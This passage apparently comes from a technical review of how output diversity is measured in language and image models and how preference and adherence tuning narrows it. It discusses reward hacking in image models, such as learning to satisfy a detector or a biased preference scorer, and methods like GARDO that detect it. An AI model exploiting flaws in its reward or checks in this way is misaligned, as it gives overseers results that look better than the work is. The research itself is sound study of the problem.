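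*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle," that are meant to have many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them and selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT.

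The model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier then sorts the answers into groups by comparing each new answer with one random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match. The number of groups is called distinct_k, where *k* is the number of answers. The classifier learned from 1,000 pairs labelled by the researchers, and it agreed with their labels on 79 of 100 further pairs. That error rate is high for a measure that depends on a chain of such judgements.

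A model could raise this count by writing nonsense, so a second score includes quality. It imagines a user who reads the first answer and, after each one, asks for another with probability *p*, set to 0.8:

$$\text{utility}_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,u_i\,p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here *u_i* is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, based on a reward model, and *n_i* is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same answer ten times, with a quality of 8, gets a utility of 1.8, while a model that gives ten different answers, each with a quality of 5, gets 5.

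Adding quality to a diversity measure changes how models rank. Of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.7 out of ten. GPT-4o gave 2.9 but had higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81. The utility score also depends on what the reward model rates highly. If preference tuning used a similar reward model, part of any gain in utility would be circular.

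### Diversity in pictures

The pairwise method works for images too. In *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward hacking in image models, the diversity score is the mean cosine distance between the features that the vision model DINOv3 computes for images in a group. This method needs no real images for comparison, but a set of garish, broken images can score well if each is broken differently. The paper's own method also uses distances between DINOv3 features as a training signal, so a high score is weaker evidence of diversity for that method than for others.

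Broadly, recall and coverage measures estimate the share of real images in a collection that have a generated image nearby in feature space. Generated images that are varied but nonsensical score poorly. However, the score depends on which collection is used, and good images unlike any in it don't raise the score.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DivGenBench, which has 3,200 prompts divided equally among four kinds of variety. Each kind has its own score:

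| Score | Calculation | Direction for more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Mean similarity between the face-recognition features of every pair of portraits | Lower |
| Style | Estimated coverage of a collection of real paintings, relative to the coverage that other real paintings achieve | Higher |
| Layout | One minus the average overlap of object positions between images from the same prompt | Higher |
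| Tone | Sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast | Higher |

The style score measures coverage. A program matches each generated image to its nearest neighbour among paintings from the WikiArt collection and counts how many different paintings it matches. It then estimates how many it would match with unlimited images, and divides that by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings. A generator stuck in one style scores low because its images keep matching the same few paintings.

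Most DivGenBench prompts specify the features that vary. One asks for a portrait of an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows and a necklace, and others name a painting style or a kind of lighting. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a model can follow diverse instructions. Generating a hundred images from "a portrait of a doctor" would instead test how much the model varies when the prompt leaves the choice open. A model could draw an old man when asked for one but draw the same young woman every time the prompt is vague. It could then do well on the identity score even though its default pictures were all alike. The layout score is the exception, since it compares several images from the same prompt.

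A bad score on DivGenBench therefore partly reflects a failure of instruction adherence, but a good score doesn't prove adherence, because the formulas for identity, style and tone do not include the prompt. A model that made the "dimly lit" scene bright and the bright one dim would get the same tone score as one that followed both prompts.

### Variety that consists of errors

Suppose we ask a base model "What is 17 × 6?" sixteen times. It gives the correct answer, 102, eight times, and a different wrong answer each of the other eight times. After tuning, it answers 102 every time. The number of distinct answers falls from nine to one, which looks like a collapse in diversity, but the number of distinct correct answers stays at one because tuning removed only wrong answers.

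Now suppose the prompt is "Name a capital city in Africa", and the base model gives 16 different correct answers while the tuned model always says Nairobi. This loss of diversity remains after we remove wrong answers.

Quality-filtered diversity separates the two cases by scoring only the outputs that pass a check. Karouzos and colleagues calculate embedding distance twice, once over all 16 outputs and once over the correct ones. They check the answer for mathematics and run tests for code. On the programming test HumanEval, the base model scored 0.411 over all outputs but only 0.123 over the correct ones. A fully tuned model scored 0.093 and 0.091, respectively. Tuning appears to remove more than three-quarters of the diversity when all outputs are counted, but about a quarter when only correct ones are.

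Filtering for correct outputs can also introduce bias. Pairwise distance requires at least two correct outputs, so a model's average excludes prompts where it has fewer. A weak base model will then be scored mostly on easy problems, which may have fewer distinct correct solutions, while the tuned model will also be scored on hard ones. Comparing the two only on prompts that both solve at least twice would reduce this bias. Stories and advice have no correct answer, so a judge or reward model is usually used to rate which outputs are acceptable, and its biases can affect which ones are counted.

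### When varied answers are wanted

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that no single idea of diversity suits every task. A story should have a different plot next time, whereas a sum should have the same answer, though the working may differ. They divide tasks into eight types:

| Type of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
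| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of a die | The outcome |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
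| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The view |

To test this, they had 11 people judge whether the two answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. The pairs came from GPT-4o and covered every type except problems with one solution. Judge models given the type of task and what should vary in it matched the majority verdicts best, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.94. Embedding distance reached 0.78, a vocabulary measure 0.63, and NoveltyBench's classifier 0.60. For questions with one correct answer, the vocabulary measure reached only 0.25, presumably because it counts a rephrased answer as different. Each type had only 15 pairs, so the overall ranking is more reliable than the results for any one type. The judge models also had an advantage, since the researchers told them each prompt's type.

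Jain and colleagues suggest that the apparent trade-off between diversity and quality may come from using the same measures of both for every task. Their evidence comes from prompting already trained models for more varied answers, so it doesn't show that tuning avoids the trade-off.

One prompt can also call for both sameness and variety. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The drug facts and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the range of treatments should be broad. A single diversity score for the whole answer would mix the two. Dhingra also distinguishes variety between answers from variety within one. A model that lists the same five treatments every time has almost no variety between answers, but each user still sees five options.

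### What to hold fixed

All these scores depend on how researchers sample from the model. Lowering the temperature makes sampling favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Top-p restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Karouzos and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 base model at its recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) and at the settings they used for every model (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95). Switching from the recommended settings to the shared ones lowered EAD by 18% on average, embedding distance by 11% and the inference score by 3%, though embedding distance rose by 10% on one news-summary task. The lower temperature and higher top-p have opposing effects on diversity, so these figures don't isolate the effect of temperature.

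The number of samples matters most for measures that count distinct answers. If a model chooses evenly among four answers, four samples will contain 2.7 different answers on average, and ten will contain 3.8. A distinct count from ten samples therefore can't be compared with one from 16. The Vendi Score has a similar problem because it can't exceed the number of outputs. Mean pairwise distance has the same expected value for any number of independent samples, though it is noisier with fewer samples.

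Output length affects the measures in different ways. Distinct-n falls with length, as in the random-word example. The inference score of Karouzos and colleagues compares sentences in the same position in each answer, so an extra opening line in one answer misaligns everything after it. They found that length did not explain differences in embedding distance between tasks. Answers to school mathematics problems and to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, averaged about 140 words each, but the embedding distances were 0.128 and 0.262. Because this comparison is between tasks, it does not rule out length as the cause of a change after tuning. To do that, a study would have to compare outputs of similar length for the same prompts.

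A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Tuned models usually get one and base models often don't, so a simple before-and-after comparison changes the format along with the model. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yun and others which found that templates themselves reduce diversity. Running the tuned model with and without its template would help separate the two effects. The request should also stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that models can give more varied answers when the prompt includes their earlier answers and a request for something different, so such answers are not comparable with independent samples.

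Comparisons of image models also need to control the starting noise. If one model's images all start from the same noise and another's each start from fresh noise, the second set will probably look more varied even if the models are identical.

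## What happens to image models tuned for prompt adherence or human preference?

Researchers have measured how training an image model to pass adherence checks affects its picture quality, and how training one on a learned preference score affects adherence and diversity. Both kinds of training can do serious damage that often doesn't show up in scores similar to the training reward.

### Training on adherence checks

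Liu and colleagues used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, one at a time. The first used GenEval's checks with partial credit, so a picture of three giraffes scored 0.75 when the prompt asked for four. The second rewarded drawing a sign with given words on it, and fell with each wrong character. The third was PickScore.

They ran each experiment with and without a KL penalty. To look for damage outside the training task, they also scored pictures for DrawBench, a general set of test prompts. The last three columns give those scores:

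| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval checks | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval checks | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text on signs | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
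| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

In the GenEval run, the penalty prevented almost all of the fall in DeQA, which rates visible damage, without reducing final adherence. The text run shows the same pattern with smaller losses. The penalty slowed training, but Liu and colleagues report that with a well-chosen β, the model eventually matched the reward of the unpenalised run and kept its picture quality, so the penalty does more than stop training early.

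Without the penalty, the PickScore run collapsed into the single style described earlier, and even different seeds (different starting noise) gave nearly the same image. The penalty prevented this and lowered PickScore by only 0.10 points. The evidence for the collapse is the images themselves, since none of the scores in the table measures diversity.

The rise to 0.95 probably overstates the gain in adherence. GenEval's detector marks many correct pictures as wrong, so a model that scores this high has probably learned, in part, to draw objects in a way the detector recognises. But much of the gain is real. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships, the penalised model's score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for object position and from 0.593 to 0.675 for number. A model trained to draw two to four objects also got better at drawing five or six, and its accuracy rose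 from 0.13 to 0.48.

Training on one kind of instruction can also harm adherence to others. When He et al. trained the same base model on text rendering without a penalty, its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. With a penalty, the score was 0.64.

### Training on a preference score

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open model from Black Forest Labs, using HPS-v2.1, a version of the HPSv2 preference scorer, as the reward. They compared Flow-GRPO, a similar method called DanceGRPO, and their own method, D²-Align. The last four columns are diversity scores from DivGenBench. Higher is better for all of them except identity.

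| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | DeQA | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.310 | 0.663 | 4.456 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 4.400 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 4.432 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 4.484 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Both GRPO methods raised the preference score but lowered the GenEval score by about 14 points. Flow-GRPO also lost three-quarters of its style coverage. The DeQA score hardly changed, so a check for visible defects would have missed nearly all of these losses. Part of the lost diversity is also lost adherence, because the two tuned models produced their usual look even when the prompts asked for dark or black-and-white pictures.

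People also noticed the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues showed 80 sets of pictures to 20 evaluators and asked which model best produced the variety the prompts requested. For tone, the evaluators chose the untuned model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

Part of the problem was the choice of reward. When Chen and colleagues added CLIPScore to the reward, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score was 0.636 instead of 0.517. Style coverage recovered less, to 0.133. Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO. With HPSv2 as the reward, its GenEval score fell only from 62.9 to 59.3. With UnifiedReward, it rose to 67.3, although the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Training on a preference score therefore doesn't always reduce adherence, and the size of any loss varies greatly with the scorer and the training settings.

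Researchers at companies that develop image generators describe the resulting look in similar terms. Chen and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, write that scorers such as HPS-v2.1 can lead to "overly smooth and glossy images". Wang and colleagues, several of them at Tencent's Hunyuan group, found severe over-saturation. *DiverseGRPO*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), some of them in Kuaishou's Kling group, shows a tuned model giving young women nearly the same face, expression and camera angle.

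LlamaGen, a third kind of image model, shows a similar loss. It builds a picture token by token, much as a language model writes text. In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained it on a mixture of CLIP, HPSv2, a quality score and a vision-language model's rating of realism, then compared its pictures with real photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Precision, the counterpart of recall, is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones.

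| LlamaGen version | Precision | Recall | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million parameters, 256 pixels | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 5.46 → 5.91 |
| 111 million parameters, 384 pixels | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 6.44 → 7.64 |
| 343 million parameters, 384 pixels | 0.83 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 3.08 → 4.24 |
| 775 million parameters, 384 pixels | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 2.78 → 3.63 |

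In all four versions, a typical picture became more realistic, but the pictures together covered less of the variety in real photographs. FID got worse each time, which fits its sensitivity to lost variety. The entropy of the model's token choices also fell, meaning the choices became more predictable. All four versions were trained with a KL penalty, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a model stays diverse. Yuan and colleagues tested only one sampling setting, so a different setting might have achieved the same precision without any training.

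### How a model converges on one look

The process starts with a bias in the scorer. HPS-v2.1, for example, gives a glossy picture a high score even when the prompt asked for minimalism and a person would rate the picture low. If the scorer rewards gloss whatever the subject, training on every prompt pushes the model toward glossy pictures.

GRPO can then turn a very small bias into a strong push, because it divides by the spread of scores, and pictures made for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly equal scores. Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Their advantages, the weights that GRPO uses in its update, are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four pictures that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get the same advantages, although the gaps between their scores are a hundred times larger. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". If the glossiest picture in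 each group leads by only a thousandth of a point, the update can still push the model strongly towards gloss.

Repeated updates then let one style take over. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe this with an equation from evolutionary theory. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in several styles, where style *k* makes up a share *w_k* of its pictures and earns an average reward *r̄_k*. Without a penalty, the shares change as

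$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,\big(\bar r_k-\bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the average reward over all the model's pictures. A style grows if it scores above the average and shrinks if it scores below. Suppose two styles start with equal shares and one scores 0.1 higher. The ratio of their shares after time *t* is e^(0.1*t*), which is 2.7 at *t* = 10 and 148 at *t* = 50. The losing style disappears even though its pictures were almost as good. Dividing by a small spread speeds this up because it makes the gap in reward larger.

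As the model generates a style less often during training, it also has fewer chances to learn that the style can score well. A scorer that rates one picture at a time can't correct this, because it gives the hundredth glossy portrait the same score as the first.

Picture quality can collapse suddenly. When Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2, it began to collapse at around step 160, even though the reward rose throughout. The damage appeared later with UnifiedReward, whose scores vary more within a group. This fits their explanation, though the two scorers also differ in other ways.

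Two results suggest that dividing by the spread isn't the main cause of the diversity loss. He and colleagues removed the division from GRPO and trained on GenEval without a penalty. Their diversity score fell from 21.84 before tuning to 15.91 without the division and 15.6 with it. Removing the division helped more in their text-rendering run, but diversity still fell to 19.37. Both rewards came from rule-based checks, though, and the division may matter more for a learned preference scorer, whose scores are closer together.

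### Tuning on fixed pairs

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO are online methods, in which the model keeps generating new images and training on their scores. Diffusion-DPO, like DPO for text, is offline and learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected images.

It can't use ordinary DPO directly because the exact probability of a picture under a diffusion model is too hard to compute. Instead it adds noise to both pictures and measures how well the model predicts that noise. A model usually predicts the noise better for pictures that it is more likely to make. If *E*(*x*) is the squared prediction error for picture *x*, the loss for a preferred picture *x_w* and a rejected one *x_l* is, in outline,

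$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\big(E_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)-E_{\theta}(x_w)\big)-\big(E_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)-E_{\theta}(x_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where θ marks the model in training and "ref" the frozen reference model. The loss falls when the model improves more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. It also falls if the model gets worse at both but loses more ground on the rejected picture, so a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has become better at making good pictures.

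The offline method has one clear protection against reward hacking, because training uses no scorer and no new pictures. The model is therefore never rewarded for generating pictures that a scorer overrates. But it still learns the preferences in the pairs. If people chose the glossier picture more often, training pushes the model towards glossier pictures.

A fixed set of pairs also limits what the model can learn. Liu et al. compared Flow-GRPO with several other methods, including a version of DPO for flow models, and found that Flow-GRPO performed much better. Online training can teach abilities the original model almost entirely lacked. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw one to nine objects, then tested the original and trained models on drawing ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, while the version trained with unpenalised GRPO succeeded 28% of the time.

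Newer offline methods are designed to extract more information from each preference pair. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToPO*, point out that Diffusion-DPO spreads each judgement evenly over the whole picture and every denoising step. If the prompt is for a robot with 42 on its chest, and one picture wins because its digits are legible, most of the update goes to the background, pose and lighting, which had nothing to do with the choice.

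ToPO directs the update in two steps. It first adds the same noise to both pictures and finds where, and at which noise levels, the reference model's errors differ most. It then gives more weight to differences that the prompt mentions, using the model's attention maps, which link words in the prompt to parts of the picture. In a blind study with SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion, raters preferred ToPO's pictures to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. Those choices don't show whether ToPO kept more variety. A fair test of offline against online tuning would compare diversity between models with equal gains in adherence.

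### Correcting the reward

D²-Align tries to remove the scorer's bias before tuning the image model. The scorer, HPS-v2.1, compares the embeddings of the prompt and the picture, as CLIPScore does. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, bringing the score closer to human judgement. They then learned a direction in the embedding space that has a similar effect, instead of searching for good words by hand.

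In the first stage, they freeze the image model and learn a vector *b*. For a prompt with embedding *e*, the method computes two shifted versions, *e*₊ and *e*₋, by adding and subtracting *b* and rescaling each to unit length. It then scores the picture against

$$\tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-)$$

which lies beyond *e*₊ on the line from *e*₋. Training chooses the *b* that gives the frozen model's own pictures the highest score. In the second stage, *b* stays fixed and the image model trains on the corrected score. A plausible reason this helps is that the original model's ordinary pictures already score well, which leaves less to gain from added gloss.

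D²-Align did better than the untuned model on all four DivGenBench scores. In a separate study, 20 evaluators compared images from five models on 100 prompts and chose D²-Align's as the best 48.2% of the time. But its GenEval score was 0.636, or 0.660 when the reward included CLIP, slightly below the untuned model's 0.663. So by this measure, it avoided most of the loss of adherence but didn't improve adherence.

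The comparison with the GRPO methods isn't quite even. D²-Align reached a lower HPS-v2.1 score and tuned the image model for only 20 steps, against 300 for the GRPO methods. The step counts aren't equivalent, because D²-Align passes the scorer's gradient directly to the image model, but some of the diversity may have survived simply because the model was tuned less strongly toward the reward. There is better evidence for the correction from a test that added it to DanceGRPO and left the other training settings unchanged, where Chen and colleagues report that it also reduced the collapse.

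In Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, a judge model compares every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. The pictures kept FLUX's original style and showed neither the over-saturation nor the darkening. The GenEval score rose from 62.9 to 70.5.

They attribute the improvement to the wider spread of win rates, which they say makes GRPO less sensitive to small biases, but this can't be the whole explanation. If a judge ranks eight pictures consistently and without ties, their win rates always run from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh, however little the pictures differ, so a group of near-identical pictures still produces a full-sized update. Win rates do limit the influence of a single picture with an extreme score, and a judge that compares two pictures directly may make fewer mistakes.

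Wang and colleagues helped separate these effects by keeping UnifiedReward as the scorer but converting its scores into win rates. This change in the form of the reward greatly reduced the dark drift, but it raised the score on their own adherence benchmark only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to the pairwise judge raised it to 69.5, so most of the gain in adherence came from the better judge.

### Restraining the training

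A developer can also keep the reward and limit how the model changes during training. A uniform KL penalty does this but slows learning, because it holds back good changes along with bad ones. GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures. It compares each picture's rank under the training reward with its average rank under two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If a picture ranks far higher under the training reward, its score probably comes from a flaw in that reward. GARDO needed to penalise only about 10% of the pictures.

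From time to time, GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the trained model back to where it started. Finally, it multiplies the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in the group. Below-average pictures aren't adjusted this way, so the model isn't rewarded for making bad pictures that are unusual.

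These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer preference scorer that took no part in the training:

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty, no division by the spread | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity adjustment | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
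| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The uniform penalty preserved quality and diversity but left adherence 14 points behind. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a uniform penalty, so training time probably explains at least part of that gap. GARDO reached 0.95 within the 2,000 steps and kept most of the quality, though its HPSv3 score was still below the original model's. Its rise in diversity is harder to interpret because the training rewards distance in the same feature space that the diversity score uses. He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their "unseen" tests, but GARDO uses both to decide which pictures to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are more independent tests.

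DiverseGRPO adds a reward for pictures that differ from the others generated for the same prompt. It groups the pictures into clusters by similarity and gives each one a bonus proportional to the square root of *N*/*n*, where *N* is the number of pictures and *n* is the size of its cluster. With 16 pictures, one that is alone in its cluster gets a bonus of 4 before weighting, and one in a cluster of nine gets 1.33. The bonus therefore depends on what else the model has produced, whereas an ordinary scorer rates each picture on its own.

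The method also changes when the penalty applies. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, since those steps settle the overall composition. But the usual KL penalty is divided by the amount of random noise, which is largest at the start, so it is weakest in the steps that affect diversity most. DiverseGRPO instead penalises changes only in the first four steps and does not divide by the noise.

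In three experiments with two image models and two preference rewards, the average perceptual distance between pictures was 14% to 19% higher than with Flow-GRPO, at similar or slightly better quality. The baseline was weak, because the researchers left out Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, which they said slowed training too much for a fair comparison. The same network, DreamSim, measured distance for both the bonus and the test. FID is a more independent measure. In the PickScore run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the FID between the tuned model's pictures and the original's was 43.1, against 56.2 for Flow-GRPO, so the tuned model stayed closer to the original but still moved a long way from it.

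*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) changes how Flow-GRPO limits the size of each update. Flow-GRPO checks how much more or less likely a sampled denoising step has become, but for images that check depends heavily on the random noise in the sample. Flow-DPPO instead calculates exactly how far the model has moved from the version that generated the images. Once that distance passes a threshold, it blocks updates that would move the model further away but allows those that bring it back.

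Ping and colleagues trained on GenEval 2 and tracked CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 on unrelated prompts. With every method, these scores rose at first and then fell. A short training run could therefore suggest that adherence training improves general quality, while a longer run with the same method would show harm. Flow-DPPO's scores fell less. With the standard sampler, the Flow-DPPO model's KL divergence from the original model was also about half of Flow-GRPO's on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and less than a quarter on the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein. With a different sampler, however, Flow-DPPO drifted further than its baseline on FLUX.2 klein.

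Training on several rewards at once raised the GenEval 2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 12.4 to 39.9 with Flow-GRPO and to 51.6 with the best version of Flow-DPPO. PickScore on the unrelated prompts also rose, from 19.99 to 22.07 and 22.51 respectively. By these scores, adherence and preference improved together. But none of the scores measures diversity, so a model that gave every picture the same glossy style could also do well on all of them.

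## How much diversity do language models lose, and at which training stage?

Language models, like image models, usually give less varied outputs after tuning. In the most detailed study, the finished versions were about two-thirds less diverse than the base model. Much of that loss came before preference tuning, while the models were learning to imitate example answers.

### Early comparisons

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. The RLHF models performed better on prompts unlike those in their training data, but their outputs were less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

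Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this work to four methods, all applied to Meta's LLaMA-7B: PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from answers labelled simply good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised training). The average of three diversity measures was similar for all the methods. On embedding distance alone, the preference-tuned models were generally less varied than the supervised model.

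Comparing a preference-tuned model only with its supervised version misses the diversity that supervised training had already removed. Suppose a base model scores 100 for diversity, the supervised model 40 and the preference-tuned model 35. Preference tuning removed an eighth of the supervised model's diversity, but the total loss from the base model is 65%, nearly all of it from before preference tuning. An early study that followed models through each stage, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that the supervised and reward-based steps affected diversity differently. The effects also depended on whether the researchers measured variety in next-token predictions or in finished outputs.

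### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including news summaries, programming, stories and contested topics. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt.

The versions belong to three lines: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct models answer directly, and their 2.2 million supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without the supervised and DPO stages.

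The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, DPO and reinforcement learning together did not reduce diversity on average. In the Instruct line, they reduced it by 28 points, or 45% of the diversity left after supervised training.

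The Vendi Score measures how many entirely different outputs a set of outputs is equivalent to. It was about 3.4 for 16 answers from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 answers from a finished Think or Instruct model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the finished Think model scored only 1.3.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the embedding distances:

| Task | Base | Think, supervised | Think, finished | Instruct, supervised | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, finished |
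|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.199 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.101 |

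Supervised fine-tuning left both the Think and Instruct lines less varied than the base model on all 15 tasks, but DPO and reinforcement learning each raised diversity on some of them. On school maths, DPO made the Instruct model more varied, and reinforcement learning then removed more diversity than DPO had added. On news summaries, the two lines ended with almost the same diversity, but Think lost its diversity in supervised fine-tuning and Instruct lost more of it in DPO.

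### How much can the training data explain?

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost diversity at different stages, so the training method can't be the whole explanation. Karouzos and colleagues point to the supervised data. Two teacher models from related lineages tend to write similar answers, and a model that imitates them learns the same narrow range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who want varied outputs to use more teacher models.

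But the study can't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised model, not the base model. That supervised model had already lost 62% of its diversity, so the 38% loss in the table is a net figure. Training on the Instruct data brought back 24 points on average and raised embedding distance on 13 of the 15 tasks. This is some evidence that broader data can restore variety to a narrowed model, but it doesn't show how much diversity the base model would lose if trained on the Instruct data alone.

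The datasets also differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data leave out the reasoning and include examples of the model calling software functions. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on datasets that differ only in how many teachers wrote the answers.

The DPO stages are hard to compare too. Think had little diversity left by then, which limited how much DPO could remove. But DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining diversity from Instruct (23 of 62 points, or 37%) than from Think (4 of 38, or 11%). The preference pairs also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and choices made by a GPT judge.

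Reasoning before answering might also reduce diversity, by leading a model to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer with an empty reasoning section. On 12 of the 15 tasks, the finished model's embedding distance changed by less than 0.06, while accuracy on harder problems fell sharply. They conclude that the loss of diversity lies in the model's weights and that skipping the reasoning doesn't undo it.

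Their summarisation results fit this conclusion less well. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, embedding distance rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. But a judge model preferred these summaries to reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summaries.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of them improved little, and a model that training has hardly changed will naturally keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% to 61% for the RL-Zero models and 93% for the finished Think model. One RL-Zero model did improve greatly on the programming test HumanEval, where its first-attempt success rate rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its embedding distance over all outputs was 0.439, close to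 the base model's 0.411, but the distance among its correct programs was only 0.071, less than the finished Instruct model's 0.091.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model's outputs can become less diverse because it makes fewer errors or because its correct answers become more alike. To separate these causes, Karouzos and colleagues measured quality-filtered diversity, the diversity among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers.

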